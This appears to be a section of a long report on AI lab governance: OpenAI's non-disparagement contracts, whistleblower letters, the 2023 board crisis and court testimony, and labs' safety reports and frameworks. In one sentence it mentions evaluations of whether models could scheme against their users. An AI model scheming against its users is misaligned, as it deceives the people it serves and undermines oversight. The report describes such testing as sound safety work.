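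On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff to confirm that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and to release them from the ban on criticism. It also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers. CNBC reported that the company would also stop enforcing non-solicitation terms, which typically bar people from recruiting former colleagues.

The release excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of past employees. Those still barred from criticising OpenAI were presumably more senior than average, since getting a promise in return takes some bargaining power, and senior people tend to know more. Ordinary duties of confidentiality also stayed in place. A spokesperson told Vox that former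 employees had always been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The statement did not commit OpenAI to keeping that policy.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, among them Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group for free.

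The signatories reasoned that labs know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. Labs have only weak duties to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee labs effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account. But broad confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet, and the signatories thought whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

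An accountant who reports that her employer has falsified its accounts is reporting a crime, and the law will often protect her. But suppose a tester finds that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and her employer releases the model anyway. If no law governs the release, she has nothing illegal to report, and her employer may be free to dismiss her for complaining. This was a strong argument for a right to warn in 2024, when almost no American law covered the release of such models. It has weakened somewhat since California passed its law on frontier labs.

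The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover shutting a critic out of tender offers as well as cancelling their equity.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
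- They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risk with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. OpenAI later told senators that it had introduced the hotline in March 2024, while AIWI says April, both before the letter. The hotline met part of the second demand, but the signatories had also wanted a channel to regulators and independent experts, and the committee consisted of OpenAI's own directors and safety leaders. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

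### Trade secrets and security

The demand to protect people who publish confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who explained why a training method was dangerous might give rivals enough detail to copy it. A precise account of how a model's safeguards failed could help somebody defeat them. The employee might also be wrong about the danger, and the information can't be made secret again once it is published.

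The signatories had anticipated much of this. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. They claimed the freedom to go directly to the public only while there was no such process. A lab could therefore prevent most leaks by creating the process they asked for, and a regulator or expert body could examine the dangerous details without the public seeing them.

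I think this is a good answer to the worry about trade secrets, but under the letter's scheme nobody decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Suppose an employee reports an alarming test to the board, and the directors investigate and conclude that the model is safe enough to release. The employee may feel the process failed, while the directors may feel it worked and she was wrong. She could then publish and claim protection. One fix would be to let the independent organisation rule on such cases, but the signatories didn't give it that power. They also mentioned trade secrets and intellectual property but not information that would help an attacker, so only their general promise to avoid unnecessary disclosure addresses the security worry.

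The scope of a confidentiality agreement also matters. In the thread that simeon_c started, one participant who had signed about three with OpenAI considered such agreements normal and reasonable, because they left him free to discuss anything he had learned elsewhere. Another replied that, in practice, people who sign are unsure what they are allowed to say and share almost nothing about the organisation. If that is typical, a right to warn that excludes "trade secrets" would leave a cautious employee about as quiet as before.

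### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

Because the feared risks were legal, the complaint that followed argued that the contracts themselves were illegal. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, OpenAI whistleblowers filed complaints in June 2024 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. A letter to the SEC's chair followed on 1 July. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quoted the letter as representing "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so it is not publicly known whether any of the 13 signatories took part.

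An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule in four ways, none of which depended on whether the company had built anything dangerous. They said the agreements banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves, in their view, contained violations. Finally, the whistleblowers said staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward people who report wrongdoing. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) also reported this last allegation.

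There is no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told The Washington Post that the agency had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. AIWI's case study, which includes events from 2026, still reports no publicly disclosed action. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence does not mean it found the agreements lawful.

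Five U.S. senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii also wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 to ask about its safety promises and its treatment of staff. According to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims*, they wanted confirmation that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and a commitment to remove other terms it could use to penalise critics, such as the power to exclude them from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that he promised not to enforce the agreements, again except for mutual ones. On tender offers, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address the senators' request.

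The next day Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024). According to AIWI, he asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. If staff had needed the company's consent, OpenAI should have had a record of who asked and what it told them. Grassley later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

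Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed up on Kwon's reply in a letter of 8 August 2024. Kwon had told the senators that OpenAI's employee handbook made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement. They also asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had suffered for using it. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these figures, so it is hard to tell whether the hotline has much effect.

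None of these letters is independent evidence about the contracts. They draw mainly on newspaper reports and the whistleblowers' own letter, sometimes carelessly. For example, Warren and Trahan attributed to the June open letter a statement about having "lost confidence" in OpenAI. That statement does not appear in the letter and closely resembles what Kokotajlo had said for himself. The letters were useful mostly because they got OpenAI to put its promises in writing.

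### Other labs

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, according to AIWI. The terms became a matter of public discussion in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. AIWI does not report that Anthropic ever threatened vested equity, which is a big difference from OpenAI's case. Still, Anthropic did not begin to remove the terms until two weeks after Vox's first article about OpenAI, and it seems to have said nothing publicly until people asked.

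Much less is known about other labs' agreements. AIWI reports scores from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on whether each company has made clear that its agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. In January 2026 Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for saying so explicitly, and OpenAI and Google each received 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero because they had disclosed no such protection. A zero means that outsiders have no assurance that staff can speak up, but it is not evidence that the company silences them. AIWI also quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which observed that OpenAI's promises did not stop other labs from proposing equally broad terms.

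### What the contracts prove

The contracts are strong evidence of how OpenAI treated its staff, since their wording is public and the company has apologised for it. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI had something specific to hide. Many companies routinely put bans on criticism in exit papers, and a lab with a spotless safety record might have done the same. The terms were also part of OpenAI's standard exit papers. Using them only for people who knew about one particular test would have been far more suspicious.

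The contracts reduce how much anyone can infer from what former staff said or left unsaid before May 2024. Silence from someone with $2 million at stake is uninformative, and their praise is not much more informative.

After OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism in May 2024, some specific accusations followed, including a former employee's complaint in July 2024 that the company had rushed its safety work to meet a launch date. Most of what followed was general, and the Right to Warn letter describes no incident at any company. That so few accusations were specific is weak evidence that the ban had concealed little serious misconduct, because OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements, which cover most facts about particular tests and meetings.

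## How decisions were made: board records and sworn testimony

A confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from answering questions in court, and several of OpenAI's former leaders testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Many of the questions were about the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. The public record of that episode is probably more complete than that of any other decision at a frontier lab, but it still has large gaps.

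### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, so they could in principle make decisions that cost investors a great deal of money. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had no seat on the board.

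Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it could withstand pressure from investors. But it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial daily.

A majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, and three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company: McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre. Sutskever and the three outsiders now had the four votes needed for a majority, which would have been five on a board of nine.

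Sutskever said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His answers appear in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a copy of court pages from October 2025 that a reader posted on the forum LessWrong. It includes only about 30 of more than 350 pages.

### What the directors said they had not been told

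On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work (Fortune (2023)). The board gave no example. The omission was damaging because staff and investors had to decide within days whom to believe, and only Altman's side was giving them reasons.

Toner gave examples in an interview six months later. She said Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The inaccurate information matters most for safety, because directors cannot test a model themselves and have no way to notice a problem if they are misinformed about who is testing it.

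Toner's sworn account was more general. In video testimony, she described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune (2026)). McCauley described the same concerns and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She added that senior executives had come to the board with worries of their own.

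One of Altman's alleged lies concerned the board itself. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic and implied some criticism of OpenAI. McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever's evidence complicates this a little, because he did at one point support removing Toner. He thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and had discussed it with Altman. The allegation is that Altman misrepresented McCauley's position, not that he invented all the opposition to Toner.

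### Sutskever's memo

Much of the board's written evidence came from a 52-page memo by Sutskever. He testified that one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. On the first page he wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, only to the three outside directors, because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a memo criticizing Brockman, which his lawyers had not handed over by the time of the deposition.

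OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The memo claimed that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. Murati had told him this too, and it had not occurred to him to ask Brockman. He had named several people the directors might want to speak to, but he did not know of anyone who had spoken to them.

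Sutskever didn't retract the memo, but he said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. That seems the right standard, and the board did not meet it. Before dismissing a chief executive for dishonesty, the directors could have spent a week interviewing the half-dozen people in the memo. They would probably reply that Altman would have found out and stopped them. That worry had some basis, given what happened when he did find out, but skipping the interviews left them with a decision they could not defend in public.

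### How staff and investors reversed the decision

Altman learned of his dismissal a few minutes before it took effect on Friday, 17 November. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that it would be consistent.

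Her remark follows from the nonprofit structure, though it sounds reckless. If directors of a nonprofit believe that their company is likely to build AGI badly, closing it could serve the mission better than carrying on. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. He had voted for the dismissal, so the four directors had apparently not agreed on how much they would sacrifice to uphold it.

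That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about this, but that the other directors were a lot more supportive. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first.

Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, which made it easy for the staff to threaten to leave. By Monday, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might resign unless the board did, including Sutskever, who later said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Under the deal that brought Altman back, D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat (Fortune, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry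 Summers also joined the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first.

The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty. OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would value it at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his own equity. For most employees, though, the two motives cannot be separated, and it is also hard to refuse to sign a letter that almost everyone else has signed. The directors kept their legal power throughout, but they gave way because using it would have left the company with almost no staff.

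### The WilmerHale review

As part of the settlement Altman agreed to an investigation. A committee of two, Taylor and Summers, chose two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to conduct it, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, in which both sides could find something to like:

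- The old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision came from a breakdown of trust, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors and customers.
- The board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- It had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

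Very little conduct *obliges* a board to dismiss a chief executive, so one could accept the last finding and still think that dismissing Altman was reasonable. The summary omits the question most people cared about, whether he had misled the directors. WilmerHale agreed that the directors had lost trust in him, but OpenAI did not publish any conclusion on whether their loss of trust was justified.

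OpenAI also did not publish a full report, and it is unclear whether one exists. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said the lawyers had "submitted their report". The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that no written report had come out, which surprised many employees. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details orally, but someone involved disputed this. If the findings were only delivered orally, later directors and regulators have no document to check them against. This is one of the clearest public examples of the documentation problem Krueger complained about.

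The reviewers' independence is also open to question, because Taylor and Summers got their seats through the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, but that he had been too far from the investigation to judge its integrity. When the review ended, the new board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, added committees and created the whistleblower hotline.

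### The safety board and GPT-4 Turbo

The sworn testimony most relevant to safety is about OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who handled legal matters, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Reuters, as quoted by Lenz). The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, because Sutskever's memo has a section on the same dispute.

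Murati is a much better witness to this than Sutskever, because Altman made the statement to her and she checked it herself. She now runs a rival AI company, which gives her some reason to think badly of OpenAI, but she also moved to rehire Altman within days of his dismissal. Her evidence supports the claim that he told her something false, but it doesn't show that he knew it was false, since he could have misunderstood his lawyers.

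It is also uncertain whether the model skipped the review. Sutskever said he didn't know. He said he had since realised that he hadn't really known in 2023 whether Altman supported or opposed the review, because he had relied on second-hand knowledge. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without the review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk at $1,500 an hour, said no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was giving his opinion on facts that Molo had asked him to assume, and the court never decided whether they were true.

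This evidence is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that the board did not act over product safety, unless the finding is read narrowly. The directors may have objected that Altman was misinforming colleagues about safety reviews even if they did not think any OpenAI product was dangerous in 2023. In that case they acted because they no longer trusted him, as the summary states, but safety was one of the things they no longer trusted him about. Taylor's statement to reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" does not convey this.

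Asked at the trial whether he was an honest person, Altman said "I believe so" and then changed this to "yes", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. When confronted with what Murati and others had said, he repeatedly replied that he had not seen their testimony.

Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 without saying what had unsettled her, later testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. She also said the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. A lawyer suggested that AI development needs enormous computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

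### How the press accounts compare

Sutskever's deposition is a rare direct check on the journalism, because lawyers read him sentences from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article and asked whether they were true. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the right moment to replace Altman. He denied having expected the staff to cheer, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. The reporter was right about the events but wrong about what Sutskever was thinking, which is roughly what one would expect from anonymous sources.

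Some of the differences are larger. According to early reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to negotiate a merger, but Sutskever remembers Anthropic's leaders being excited about the idea on a call. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. In the published deposition, he said only that he had considered Altman's removal for that long, and that he had collected the screenshots when directors asked for them. Courtroom reports can also contain small errors. Piedmont Exedra's account of Campbell's testimony dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but OpenAI had disbanded it in May of that year.

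Sutskever testified under oath, but he answered many questions by saying he did not remember. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties would tend to make him kinder to OpenAI, which is a reason to take his criticism of Altman more seriously.

### The outcome of Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). He also wanted Altman removed. Altman testified that Musk himself had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his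 car company, Tesla (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)).

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. Nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in 2024 and said he had understood what was happening only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to know much earlier, and the jury agreed (Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*).

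The court therefore did not decide whether Altman lied to anyone or whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and a separate antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft was still unresolved in May (SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. That may well describe Musk's motives, but it does not apply to Murati, Toner or McCauley, who did not sue.

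Safety took up a fairly small part of the case. The judge made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). Sutskever's memo is the only exhibit discussed in the published deposition that deals with a safety decision, in its section on the deployment safety board. Much of the other material that drew attention, such as Brockman's work journals, concerned money and control.

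### Senate testimony, a court brief and the OpenAI Files

Four former insiders had already testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024: Toner, William Saunders of OpenAI's former Superalignment team, Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Toner told the senators that her time on the board had taught her how fragile a company's internal guardrails are when money is at stake. Saunders said that for long periods OpenAI's security had weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An investigator with access to the old systems could check his claim, unlike most of the statements people made on leaving. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses since then.

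In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Krueger, Campbell, Kokotajlo and Saunders, filed a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The group argued that this control was central to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain. The brief is useful evidence of what OpenAI told its staff because the twelve heard it firsthand, but nobody cross-examined them.

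Two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files that June. It compiles documents and press reports on the restructuring, Altman's honesty, directors' conflicts of interest and the company's safety culture. It is a good index, but most of the material was already public, and some of the accusations about November 2023 originate with the same few people. Separate reports of Altman's "pattern of lying", for example, may all be based on Sutskever's memo, which relied largely on Murati's screenshots.

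### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object to its restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. When the restructuring went through in October, the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion.

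The two officials obtained several conditions related to safety. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's. OpenAI must also give notice of major changes to its governance.

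On paper these terms are strong, and they met much of what the twelve former employees had asked for. Their weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect. These directors must disregard shareholders' interests on safety questions but consider them on other matters. Schizer separately objected at the trial that the nonprofit had given up a lot of value without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford.

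### The bodies now meant to decide

| Body | Members | Power over a release | What outsiders are not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders from several departments, whom OpenAI's leadership appoints | Recommends safeguards; the leadership decides | Who they are, and how often the leadership overrules them |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | In September 2024: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer | Can delay or halt it | Its minutes and votes |
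| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees at its launch in 2023, none with a financial stake in the company | None directly; it chooses some of Anthropic's directors and, over time, a majority | The 2023 announcement did not give the size of the shareholder vote that can change the trust |

Altman sat on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 and left that September, when the company made it independent of management. The 2023 board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and the directors found that they couldn't use it without wrecking the company. The committee can hold back a single model for a month, and employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over that, as 745 did in 2023. But this power is useful only if the members learn about problems in time, which McCauley complained the old board did not. Like that board, they depend on the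 company's staff for information. Outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used its power, and in 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release.

The trustees of Anthropic's trust hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, who can supervise or replace the chief executive. Because the trustees have no equity, they have no personal reason to favour a profitable launch. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has described this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong, and it would also let investors take away the trustees' power in a dispute.

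Nothing on the scale of November 2023 has publicly tested the trust. If its directors ever tried to remove Amodei against the wishes of his staff, they would face much the same problem as OpenAI's directors did, because the trust does nothing to stop employees from leaving. Sutskever, who was involved in the OpenAI dispute, doubts that structures will much affect who ends up in charge of AGI. He testified that it would most likely be someone good at handling power, and that the choice would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

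## What labs published about safety: reports, frameworks and outside scores

Transparency is one of the easier items on Krueger's list for outsiders to check, because labs post safety reports and rules on their websites, although the minutes of OpenAI's safety committee are not public. Documentation is harder to check, because the reports a lab publishes are not the records its staff work from. The former OpenAI employee who called details of the company's safety procedures "very siloed" also told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether anyone had done it. This is one anonymous person's view, but it is closer to a complaint about record-keeping than anything the better-known former employees said.

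Google and several other leading AI companies made the main promise in July 2023, when they told the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" (quoted in Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*). The pledge set no deadline, and a company could argue that a particular release was not significant.

### From test results to a system card

Stelling, Murray and colleagues describe much of OpenAI's process in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the research group SaferAI. It goes roughly like this:

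1. Staff test the model for each danger the company tracks, such as help with making biological weapons. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, so testers at the leading labs also try versions without the training to refuse, and give the model extra tools.
2. They write up the results in one report for the Safety Advisory Group, and the safeguards the model needs in another.
3. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.
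4. For major launches, OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the results for each danger and its reasons for releasing the model.

The public version is the company's own summary, so its value depends on what the company includes. Suppose a card reports that a model correctly answered 70% of questions about handling viruses. To interpret this, a reader needs to know how human experts score and whether the tested version could refuse. A human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, would be even better.

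A complete card would also name the outside testers and state whether they worked before the launch, who paid them and whether they could publish their findings. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and none of the companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. It had promoted the model as its most capable yet, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google published a model card about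 three weeks after the release, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", as Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

Google's reason for the delay, that the model was experimental, is weak. That label warns customers that a product may be unreliable, but it doesn't make the product less useful to somebody with bad intentions. Google could fairly say that a late report still kept the White House pledge, which had no deadline. But for three weeks the public could use the model with no way to judge the company's tests.

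The dispute continued into August, when British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)). In April, the company had not answered direct questions about the institute's role. Its August statement, as Fortune quoted it, did not make clear whether the institute had tested the model before its release to the public.

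OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would publish no system card because the model was "not a frontier model". This is a better reason than Google's, because a report on a model weaker than those already available would add fairly little. However, OpenAI decides for itself which models count as frontier, and outsiders would need the test results to check. OpenAI had also been inconsistent in applying the distinction. Obsolete points out that it released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, in which it described the tool as a frontier model.

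xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its safety framework to share test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published the following month. This is the most troubling of the 2025 cases, because xAI removed a limit after building a model that went over it. It might have had a good technical reason, but it gave outsiders no way to tell.

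### Whether reports improved in 2026

The three leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now publish fairly extensive test results for their main models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, reviewers gave each of the three a C+ for how they assess risk. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of dangers. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research by themselves or scheme against the people using them. Google DeepMind came slightly behind the other two because its model cards gave less detail. Meta had done more testing than before, while one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including no data on AI research.

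Some of the most useful evidence is still missing. None of the nine companies in the index had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and almost none had a properly independent review of its tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, which gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

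OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Disclosing this is good for transparency, but letting employees use a model widely before outsiders have finished testing it is poor practice. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal deployment, so readers can't tell from their reports whether they do the same.

So the reports have become fuller since Google's missing card of spring 2025, but readers still depend almost entirely on the companies' own word.

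### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1. The new version explained the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee in more detail. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests matter because somebody who steals a model, or has permission to customise it, could do the same training. OpenAI also dropped a programme for finding new kinds of risk, which it had included in the first version because its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

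The most disputed change was a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also said it would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

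A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding its own and loses customers to a less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors take fewer precautions.

Critics reply that if every lab reasons like this, standards will fall across the industry. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could lower its standard to 90% and still be stricter than the rival. A third company that measured itself against OpenAI could then lower its standard too. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process without stopping it, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

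### Anthropic's pledge to pause

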